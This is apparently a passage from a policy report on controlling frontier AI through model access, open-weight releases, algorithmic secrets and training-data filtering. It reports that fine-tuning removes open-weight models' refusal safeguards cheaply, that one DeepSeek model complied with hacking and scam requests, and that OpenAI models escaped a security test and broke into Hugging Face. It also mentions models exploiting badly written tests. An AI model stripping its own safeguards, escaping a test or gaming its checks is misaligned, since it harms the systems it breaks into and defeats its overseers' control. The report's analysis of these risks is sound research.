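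The government may not need to win the legal argument to get companies to comply. A large American company has strong reasons to cooperate with officials who can cut off access to its newest product overnight, even if a court might later side with the company. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the government's request, and its chief executive complained only mildly about the process. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". S&P Global (2026) reported that he was answering a question about companies that might not volunteer their models for testing. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order to Anthropic, and said that the law did not require them to.

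### What vetted access kept

The exemption of 26 June restored part of the benefit of Mythos 5 without opening the model to the public. The approved organisations included operators and defenders of critical infrastructure, which have the most use for a model that finds vulnerabilities. Their work can also protect people without access, because a flaw that one company finds in widely used software can be fixed for everyone. Vetting organisations also avoided most of the nationality problem, because the exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic only had to know which organisation was using the model.

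The list did not help small companies like Legion or people who wanted Fable 5 for ordinary work. Foreign governments were also still waiting for access. The order had cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of access had set back allies' cyber capabilities. Approved users could also lose access, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

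Vetting also requires judging the partners themselves. Semafor reported that American officials had worried about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. After the order ended, Anthropic still gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations and consulted the government about adding more. Anyone who could use Anthropic's services got Fable 5 with the new classifier.

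## Published model weights: what can be controlled after release

Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 in one evening because the weights were on its own servers. Moonshot AI gave up that power over Kimi K3.1 Pro when it made the weights public on 4 November 2026. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026), published the same day, examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could carry it out. Governments can still restrict quite a lot after a release, but mostly what lawful users do with the model.

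### Why publication cannot be undone

If Moonshot deleted K3.1 Pro from every website it controls, people who had already downloaded the file could post it again. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that a legal prohibition also cannot recall weights once they are on somebody's server.

Moonshot also cannot see what people do with the model on their own hardware, a drawback of open models noted by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024). Anthropic could apply a new classifier to every Fable 5 user, but if Moonshot published a safer version of K3.1 Pro, nobody would have to install it, and people who wanted the old version for harmful purposes would keep it.

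A hosted model's classifiers are separate programs, so someone who downloads a model can run it without them. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The results of that training are stored in the same weights as everything else the model learned, and a user can undo them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning costs very little compared with the original training.

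Researchers have tried to build tamper-resistant safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but the results have been discouraging. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) described the built-in safeguards of open-weight models as easy to bypass. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cited research from May 2026 in which such safeguards were removed "quickly and painlessly". No published method gives reliable assurance that a safeguard will last once users can change the weights. Even a safeguard that most people couldn't remove would protect the public only until one skilled person removed it and posted the altered model. With K3.1 Pro, Moonshot also tried leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data.

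Some open-weight models need little or no tampering before they will help with harmful requests. The American testing centre CAISI asked one DeepSeek model for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds. According to Just Security, the model complied with every request, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

### The case for openness and the case against

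In July 2026, after Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 but before it released the weights, American officials began threatening action against Chinese AI companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of copying American models by distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reported the industry's response, an open letter dated 24 July. More than 270 organisations had signed the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), by August. Google and OpenAI signed it even though their best models are closed, but Anthropic did not.

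The signatories argued that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and do not depend on a single supplier. Outside researchers can examine the models for weaknesses, whereas a closed model may fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. The signatories admitted that developers cannot control released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they thought defenders needed models as capable as those attackers use.

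Many of these companies would profit from more open models, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them and cloud companies rent those chips out. Developers of closed models have the opposite interest. Uren repeated a claim from an Axios source that every three to five months the leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models.

The best evidence for the defenders' argument also comes from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, but their safeguards interfered because the laboratories could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. This let it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and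 no sensitive data left the company.

This shows that defenders sometimes need a model with few safeguards. It is weaker evidence that such a model has to be public, because a laboratory could approve defenders in advance, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5. Even with approval, Hugging Face would have had to send its data to somebody else.

The same incident supports the case against openness. OpenAI had turned off its models' safeguards for the test, so the attack gives a rough idea of what people could do with an equally capable open-weight model after removing its refusals. Uren expected open-weight models to reach that level soon. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cited a British government estimate that these models were four to seven months behind in cyberattack skills. Uren nevertheless opposed an outright ban.

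The letter's signatories compared open weights with open-source software, which is often more secure because many people check it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* rejects the comparison because users can remove a model's safeguards with minimal effort. Users of open-source software have good reason to install a repair when someone finds a flaw, but a criminal has no reason to install a safer model. The argument about defenders also works better for software than for biology, because a company can sometimes repair a program within days, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine that quickly.

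Foreign governments have a further reason to want open weights, since nobody can switch off a model that a country has already downloaded. A downloaded model protects them from a cutoff like the American order of June 2026, which ended foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are building language models. Of the 40 that disclose their approach, 23 use an open-weight model as a base for at least some of their work. People worry about misuse of open weights for the same reason that these governments value them, which is that a downloaded model can't be withdrawn.

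Published weights give a country some independence, but *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) points out that it still needs chips, cloud services and the next release. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system combining DeepSeek's model with Huawei's chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma thought the dependence on Chinese models was still shallow, because a ministry could retrain on an American one fairly quickly, but that it might deepen as engineers and software became tied to Chinese products.

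### Export rules and free speech

American export regulations exempt software that has already spread widely among the public, as Harvard Law Review noted when discussing the order to Anthropic. The exemption is partly practical, since a licence is pointless once any foreigner can download the software. It also keeps the government from requiring licences for publication, a requirement Daniel Bernstein objected to in the encryption case.

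*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the AI Diffusion Rule for making a similar exception for published weights. A laboratory with a powerful enough closed model might have needed a licence to send the weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for the whole world. Another Just Security article explains that without the exception, developers would have to vet their users, so their models would no longer be open.

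A licence requirement for publishing weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Vagle considered it unclear whether weights are speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, thought they probably are not. They compared weights with object code, which the appeal judges in Bernstein's case declined to protect. Engineers discuss training algorithms and write them in readable code, but they don't discuss a model's trillions of weights individually. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also argued against protection. But the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

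The comparison with object code is good, but it may not settle the question, because the Bernstein opinion is not binding and a ban would also affect people other than the developer. Mark and Scher thought the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a language model. They also cited the argument that Americans have a right to receive speech from abroad, a right the Supreme Court upheld for foreign propaganda in 1965. American users of K3.1 Pro could therefore try to challenge a ban on downloading it, even if Moonshot itself had no rights to assert.

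How the government restricts a release may matter more than whether weights are speech. Courts presume that an outright ban on publication is unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher expected courts to be more lenient towards a system in which developers apply for approval under fixed procedures, even if weights count as speech. They thought Congress would have to pass a new law to create such a system, and worried that the agency running it would be too slow to keep up with AI.

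### What a government can still control

Khawam argued that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. A government could target the release itself, the companies that host the model or use it in their business, its own purchases, or the developer's chips and finances.

Stopping the release is the only one of these measures that keeps a model away from criminals. An approval system could require developers to test a model both with its safeguards and after fine-tuning has removed them. Officials can reverse their decision on a hosted model after it launches, but they can't undo the release of open weights. The American government's voluntary safety reviews nevertheless appear to leave out open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls banning these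 models a terrible idea, but says their developers should still have to reduce the risks.

Once the weights are public, hosting is the easiest thing to restrict. Few people own enough chips to run a model like Kimi K3, so most would use it through a cloud company. Sharma reported that the Trump administration was considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The Commerce Department also has a programme for blocking technology transactions that endanger national security. In 2024 it used the programme to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

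Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 makes hosting easier to regulate. It requires any company that sells access to the model and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* explains that such an agreement is much more clearly a transaction the government can block than a plain download is. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat a plain download as an exempt transfer of information.

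Large American cloud companies would probably obey a hosting ban, but an attacker could use a foreign host or rent ordinary servers and load the weights onto them. A ban might make misuse harder to detect, because hosts can monitor their customers but nobody monitors a private copy. Requiring hosts to test models and add safeguards would make more sense. At present they may do very little testing. Just Security quotes Microsoft's statement that the models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

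Business use is harder to police. The Kimi K3 licence lets a company run the model internally without an agreement or payment, so officials would have few records to check. Businesses may also use a Chinese model without knowing it, because the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have built models from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) into their products. The reasons for restricting business use mostly concern the user's own security. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt mentioned topics politically sensitive in China. Published tests of each model would help companies avoid such problems without a ban.

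Governments have far more control over what they buy for themselves. According to Sharma, every restriction on Chinese models that Congress has passed works through government purchasing. The defence bill of December 2025, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models within 30 days. Purchasing rules can also influence companies that sell to the government. Just Security cites federal guidance on protecting sensitive information, which began as voluntary advice and later became a condition of defence contracts. But these rules only protect the government from using bad models, and don't protect the public from people who misuse capable ones.

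Controls on the developer's chips come too late for a model that is already public. The American rule on rented computing took effect 15 days after Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, so it can affect only later models. It may well do so, since Kratsios said Moonshot had used advanced chips in Thailand, which the rule covers, as well as chips it obtained directly.

Sanctions are also mainly useful against a developer's next model. The Entity List limits exports to a listed firm, but it does not stop Americans from downloading the firm's work. Zhipu was already on the list when it published GLM 5.2, and Hugging Face, an American company, used the model anyway. Treasury sanctions would do more, because they could stop American companies from signing hosting agreements with Moonshot and so reduce its income. They would have much less effect on a developer that gave its model away without asking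 for contracts or money.

### The eight conditions before and after release

| Condition | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Weak: the weights are a file, though on guarded servers | None: a few chips are enough to run a copy |
| Few holders | Yes: the developer | No: anyone who has downloaded it |
| Recognisability | Yes: the developer knows which file it is | Partly: altered copies are harder to identify |
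| No other source | Only if no similar model is already public | No |
| Skill barrier | High for someone who would have to steal the weights | Low, and lower still through a host |
| Limited civilian demand | Partly: nobody depends on the model yet | No: businesses and governments build on it |
| Acceptance | Disputed by industry and untested in court | Low, except in government purchasing |
| Leak tolerance | Very low: one publication is enough | None: everyone can already have a copy |

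Civilian demand changes more gradually than the other conditions. A ban on the day after a release would disrupt few people, but it would become more expensive as companies built products on the model. The removal of Chinese telephone equipment from rural American networks shows the risk of such delays. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, and the approved costs later rose to $4.98 billion. Replacing a model should usually be much easier than replacing radio equipment, but the businesses that use it will still object. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the Business Software Alliance was telling lawmakers that these models lower costs in many industries.

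### When the publisher is in another country

Controlling weights before release seems practical only for a government with authority over the developer. The United States could require OpenAI or Meta to get approval before publishing weights, but it cannot require this of Moonshot, a Chinese developer. Another Just Security article argues that if the United States restricted only American developers, users around the world would turn to Chinese models. Someone looking for a dangerous model could do the same, so an American approval system would achieve little while Chinese models of similar ability were freely available.

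China could stop Moonshot from publishing, but it has had good reasons not to. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains that open releases help make up for China's shortage of computing power and give its chip manufacturers models to design for. The releases also exploit the United States' lack of legal tools for controlling published weights. Uren doubted that a government so concerned with order would tolerate increasingly dangerous releases for long.

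In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI and for laws, monitoring and early warning systems to keep AI secure (CNAS, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026). Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and security. Cheung and Wang thought it was moving towards a tiered system, in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

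Beijing announced draft export controls on AI technology in October. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026) took this as a sign that Beijing's support for open weights might be weakening. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempted technology already public through open-source releases and promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro less than three weeks later.

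## Algorithmic insights: how reasoning models spread between laboratories

Publishing a model's weights gives other people that model, and publishing the training method also helps them build their own. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and kept most of the training method secret. Four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a comparable model called R1. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on how it had trained the model.

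### What OpenAI was keeping secret

The method made models much more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, the successor to o1. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. But o3 had a capability score of 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

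Reinforcement learning for a reasoning model works best on problems whose answers a computer can check:

1. The developer takes a model that has finished pre-training and gives it a maths problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts, each with its reasoning.
3. A simple program compares the final answers with the correct one, or runs the code.
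4. The training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

Developers don't have to show the model how to reason. DeepSeek's software compared each attempt's score with the average for all attempts at the same problem. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right answer is 0.75 above average and a wrong one is 0.25 below. The software also divided these differences by their standard deviation. If all 16 attempts are right, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the developer needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

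DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero this way, with no human examples of reasoning. Its score on a difficult American maths competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. Next it had the model produce many answers, kept the best and trained on about 800,000 examples, made up of these answers and other material, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A final round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and less harmful.

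### What outsiders knew before R1

Researchers had known since 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out the steps. DeepSeek published its scoring method in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, and by the end of that year it also had a strong pretrained model to start from.

It lacked proof that combining these things on a large scale would pay off. OpenAI provided the proof by releasing o1. It also disclosed in the announcement that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and that results kept improving with more training and more thinking time. It did not disclose how it rewarded the model or which problems it used. It hid o1's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

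These hints left a lot to work out. Many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, or that a second model graded each step. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither had worked well.

The United States gave similar hints about the atomic bomb. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it published an official history of the Manhattan Project, the Smyth Report, which left out important technical details. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how the Soviet Union used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for thousands of engineers. General Groves, who ran the project, thought the technical details needed guarding. His critics thought the general outline would save a rival more time than the details would, and the historian Michael Gordin judged them mostly right.

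Nobody knows how long DeepSeek would have needed to develop R1 without having seen o1. Another Chinese laboratory, Moonshot AI, published a similar method in the same week as R1, which suggests that a competent team had little left to work out. But both laboratories had seen o1, so neither discovered its method entirely independently.

### How insights leave a laboratory

The easiest way to learn a method is to read about it, but laboratories now publish less. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. Secrecy has also affected safety research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, got unusual access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic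 in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the decision "took some consideration" because the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood. He wanted laboratories to agree on safety limits based on this measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's figures and noted that laboratories rarely share such data. These figures show competitors how fast a laboratory is improving, but not the methods it uses to improve.

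Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them. California does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so laboratories there rely on trade-secret law. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files while he had a job offer from OpenAI. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI computing systems while secretly involved with Chinese companies.

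Both cases involved copied files, which leave evidence. It would be much harder to prove that a researcher had told new colleagues which approach works. The engineer arrested over the recording device at OpenAI was accused of targeting this sort of conversation.

Outsiders can also learn from open-weight models. Anyone could read R1's reasoning in full, whereas OpenAI had hidden o1's. DeepSeek also published six smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. Developers of open-weight models have kept improving the later stages of training since then. Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose pretraining was equally good in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. The newer models were more capable, and they improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from borrowed methods and how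 much from new ones.

Outsiders can also infer a lot from a product and a company's public remarks. Users could see that o1 took longer over hard questions and that OpenAI charged for reasoning it didn't show them. In November 2026 a forum writer tried to reconstruct two years of OpenAI's training history from release dates and a comment by its president, Greg Brockman (gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*). Such guesses may be wrong, but a rival can test the promising ones.

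People can discover a laboratory's algorithmic insights without any contact with it. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, people try to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. It warned that the list of records leaves out ideas that failed, and that a model with 124 million weights may train very differently from one with more than 100 billion.

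The startup Magic had far fewer chips than the largest laboratories, so it worked on efficiency. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computing power, for roughly $500,000.

### Ideas and know-how

The simple idea behind R1 is to reward a model for correct answers to problems that a computer can check. A laboratory that knows this still has to find enough suitable problems, stop the model from exploiting badly written tests and keep thousands of chips working together. It also has to learn which approaches fail. Laboratories seldom describe their failed approaches, but DeepSeek described two, which saved its competitors some of this work.

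Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's employees, but they passed on both ideas and engineering. Two of them independently supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists copied for their first test in 1949. The spies delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material, including plans of a uranium plant.

Soviet spies could not send home the judgement that scientists acquire by working with better scientists. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls this research taste, a sense of which problems are worth attempting, and argues that it matters in AI research too. A rival could hire people who have it, but the Soviet Union never fully trusted the spies it brought home, which limited their usefulness.

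The historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which would mean the spies saved it two to three years. Gordin was less sure that they saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so thoroughly, but he agreed that the spies removed a lot of uncertainty. Holloway also noted that the scientists could use the material only because they were already so advanced. DeepSeek was similarly advanced in AI when o1 appeared, whereas a small criminal group would not be.

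Even a strong laboratory may need time to get the full benefit of a published method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. That is roughly when reasoning models arrived, though o1 came out five months later. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the forum writer nostalgebraist noticed that OpenAI's models accounted for this speed-up and that Anthropic's had a similar one only in late 2025. He suggested that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning had reached Anthropic about a year after OpenAI.

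If so, Anthropic did not get the full benefit until many months after DeepSeek published its recipe. But the data are sparse, and many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that help its researchers.

### Do the best insights need the most chips?

If a method works well only in very large training runs, chip controls also restrict the method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with old and new methods and measuring how much more computing power the old method needed to reach the same result.

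Most changes to the transformer since 2017 made little difference individually, usually reducing the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the reduction was about the same at every model size tested. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design it replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9.

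The switch from LSTMs to transformers was different because its advantage grew with scale. To reach a modest standard of prediction, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer, and to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the larger training runs of 2023:

| Source of the gain | Estimated saving in computing power |
|---|---|
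| Switch from LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 times |
| Smaller changes that work at any scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. At a very small scale, however, all the progress might amount to only about a 20-fold gain, less than hardware improved over a decade. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that developers with large computing budgets had gained much more from new algorithms than small developers had. They also thought that limits on computing power would make such algorithms harder to discover, because a great idea may look mediocre in a small test.

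Their largest transformer had 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation and sensitive to small errors in the trend. They also did not test reinforcement learning. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), fitted statistical models to historical results and found that such gains looked negligible. Controlled experiments are better evidence than historical comparisons, where newer algorithms and bigger budgets tend to arrive together, but these experiments would need to be repeated with much larger models.

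Two podcasters, Patel and Han (2026), reached a compatible result using a different approach in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. They argued that research on methods had mainly made very large training runs possible by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory.

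When an algorithm's benefit grows with scale, chip controls limit that benefit more the further behind the restricted party is. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a method that saves 10 per cent in a small training run but is four times as efficient in one with 100,000 times as much computing power. A Chinese laboratory with a tenth of its American rival's computing power might still get most of the benefit, while a group with a few GPUs would get almost none. Chip controls may therefore deny small groups almost all the benefit of some insights but only reduce it for a rival state.

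DeepSeek put the cost of R1's reasoning stages at about $294,000 at rental prices, so chip controls could hardly have stopped the company from building R1 once it had a good pretrained model. But when DeepSeek applied the same reinforcement learning to a much smaller model, the result was worse than training that model on R1's answers.

Magic's result is the main evidence on the other side, since its methods saved a great deal of computing power in fairly cheap training runs. A laboratory short of chips has an especially strong reason to seek such methods. The Soviet bomb programme shows that good enough information can weaken a control on materials. The Western allies had tried to buy up the world's good uranium ore, but the stolen plutonium design let the Soviet Union manage with poor ore. A government that relies on chip controls therefore has a reason to worry about stolen algorithms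 as well.

### Two developments in 2026

OpenAI's unpublished methods may have become more valuable, judging by the loss figures it published in November. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to those figures. On a logarithmic scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

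The claim that secret methods caused the change is an inference, though. gw offered a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentioned a concern that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. He doubted this, but OpenAI had tested its models on only a small amount of text. Even on gw's account, some of the accumulated research was presumably unpublished, so rivals may have more to learn from OpenAI's pretraining than they did in 2024.

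AI systems that find new algorithms could instead shorten the time that an algorithm stays secret. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. Estimates of how much AI already helps researchers vary. METR (2026) cited a roughly fourfold gain from Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview and a roughly twofold gain from its own work, and advised caution about both estimates. In Anthropic's survey, 4 of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

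The claim that AI will speed up rediscovery is also an inference. A rival with capable agents could test hundreds of ideas that its staff would never have time to test, and might find an insight without any leak. This seems most likely for methods that show their value in small experiments. For methods that need scale, the company with the most chips would still have the advantage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until there is enough computing power to use them. The leading laboratories also have stronger models than the ones they release, so using AI for research could extend their lead even as secrets leak faster.

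### China's draft list

China's draft export controls, announced in October 2026, list 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers Chinese companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology that is already public, including papers and open-source releases, AsiaOne reported. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

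The exemption follows the same logic as the American one for published software. Under these rules, DeepSeek could keep explaining the R1 recipe to foreigners, but a Chinese company might need a licence to sell an unpublished recipe to a foreign partner. It is less clear how officials would treat a laboratory's first publication of a new method, since the method is not public until then. The promised simpler licensing for open-source exports suggests that officials do not want to stop such releases.

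A list like this can govern contracts between companies and perhaps discourage some joint projects, but it would do little about researchers who move abroad and remember their former laboratory's methods.

### How algorithmic insights meet the eight conditions

An algorithmic insight has no physical bottleneck of its own, but if it is useful only at large scale, access to chips can limit its use. When a laboratory first discovers an insight, few people know it, though that may already mean dozens of employees. Other sources of it then appear quickly. OpenAI's lead over the best outsiders with o1 lasted about four months, whereas academics took a few years to reinvent the British government's secret cryptography.

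Important algorithmic insights are harder to recognise than important weights. A laboratory knows which file holds its best model, but it may not know which of many small improvements will matter until it has tried them in a large training run. An official reviewing papers before publication would be even less able to identify the important ones.

Algorithmic insights are hard for amateurs to use but easy for the rivals that governments worry about most. Civilian demand is broad because universities and companies everywhere use published methods and benefit from cheaper training. Laboratories readily keep methods secret for commercial reasons, but they would probably resist a government that told them what they could publish. An American researcher could also object that a scientific paper is protected speech.

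How much leakage a laboratory can tolerate depends on what leaks. A single remark can permanently give away the central idea. Engineering knowledge leaks in pieces, so a rival that gets one document may still need months to work out the rest, and by then the laboratory may have a better method.

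## Training data: filtered text and restricted biological datasets

A laboratory repeating DeepSeek's published recipe still needs training data, and a government could try to restrict its access to some of that data. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of their own models' training data without anyone else's cooperation. For ordinary text, only filtering could realistically work, but some biological data is scarce enough that a government could restrict it.

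### Why nobody can withhold ordinary text

Many organisations already have copies of the web pages, books and code that language models learn from. Researchers have cleaned large parts of the web and posted the results for anyone to download. Rathi and Radford (2026) trained the models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* on one of these collections and took medical articles for some of their tests from another. A government that wanted to deny a rival this text would have to recover every copy.

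A developer that lacked suitable text could also have another model write some. Fortune (2026) reported that the American startup Thinking Machines used Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its own model. Such synthetic text is good for teaching skills and styles of answer, but it is a poorer source of new facts because a model can only write what it has learned or can work out.

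Copyright and licences restrict some training data, but they mostly determine who has to pay. In 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but had no right to keep a library of pirated ones, and the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. A rival state or a criminal could ignore such a ruling.

Privacy rules come closer to denying people access to data. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) screen requests for individual people's genetic data (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*). They can do this because the data were never on the open web.

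### Training a model without dangerous facts

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model stays ignorant of a subject if its developer removes that subject from the training text. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from all the text. For the others, they filtered out biology that might help someone make a weapon:

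1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology.
2. A program searched all the training text for these terms. It passed every document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92 per cent.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could then read the flagged documents and rescue the harmless ones.

The strictest version skipped the third step and discarded everything the program had flagged. A milder version used the classifier in the last stage of training, where it cut the number of discarded documents by almost half. Running the classifier took less than one per cent of the computing power needed to train the model.

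To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless biology related to weapons. Someone who knew no biology could score 46 per cent by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on common sense, reading and subjects other than biology did not noticeably fall.

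The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of text about risky biology, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. One of the best of these safeguards failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models.

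Ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle in itself, since each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which someone could probably rent for around $100. O'Brien and colleagues thought an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on, and noted that their documents and test questions had cost over $200,000 to produce. But an attacker would not need the test questions. The researchers also withheld the documents their filter had removed, but they published the filter's code, and the web text came from a public collection.

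Changing the training method can slow relearning further. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical articles to reach the level of an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.

A filtered model can still use facts that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when they could see the abstract. Filtering may therefore achieve little if the model can search the web. The researchers pointed out that the user could have searched too, so the model might not help much. But a model may find and explain a paper that a novice would never have understood. Adding a safeguard after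 training reduced the problem, but none of their models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied facts.

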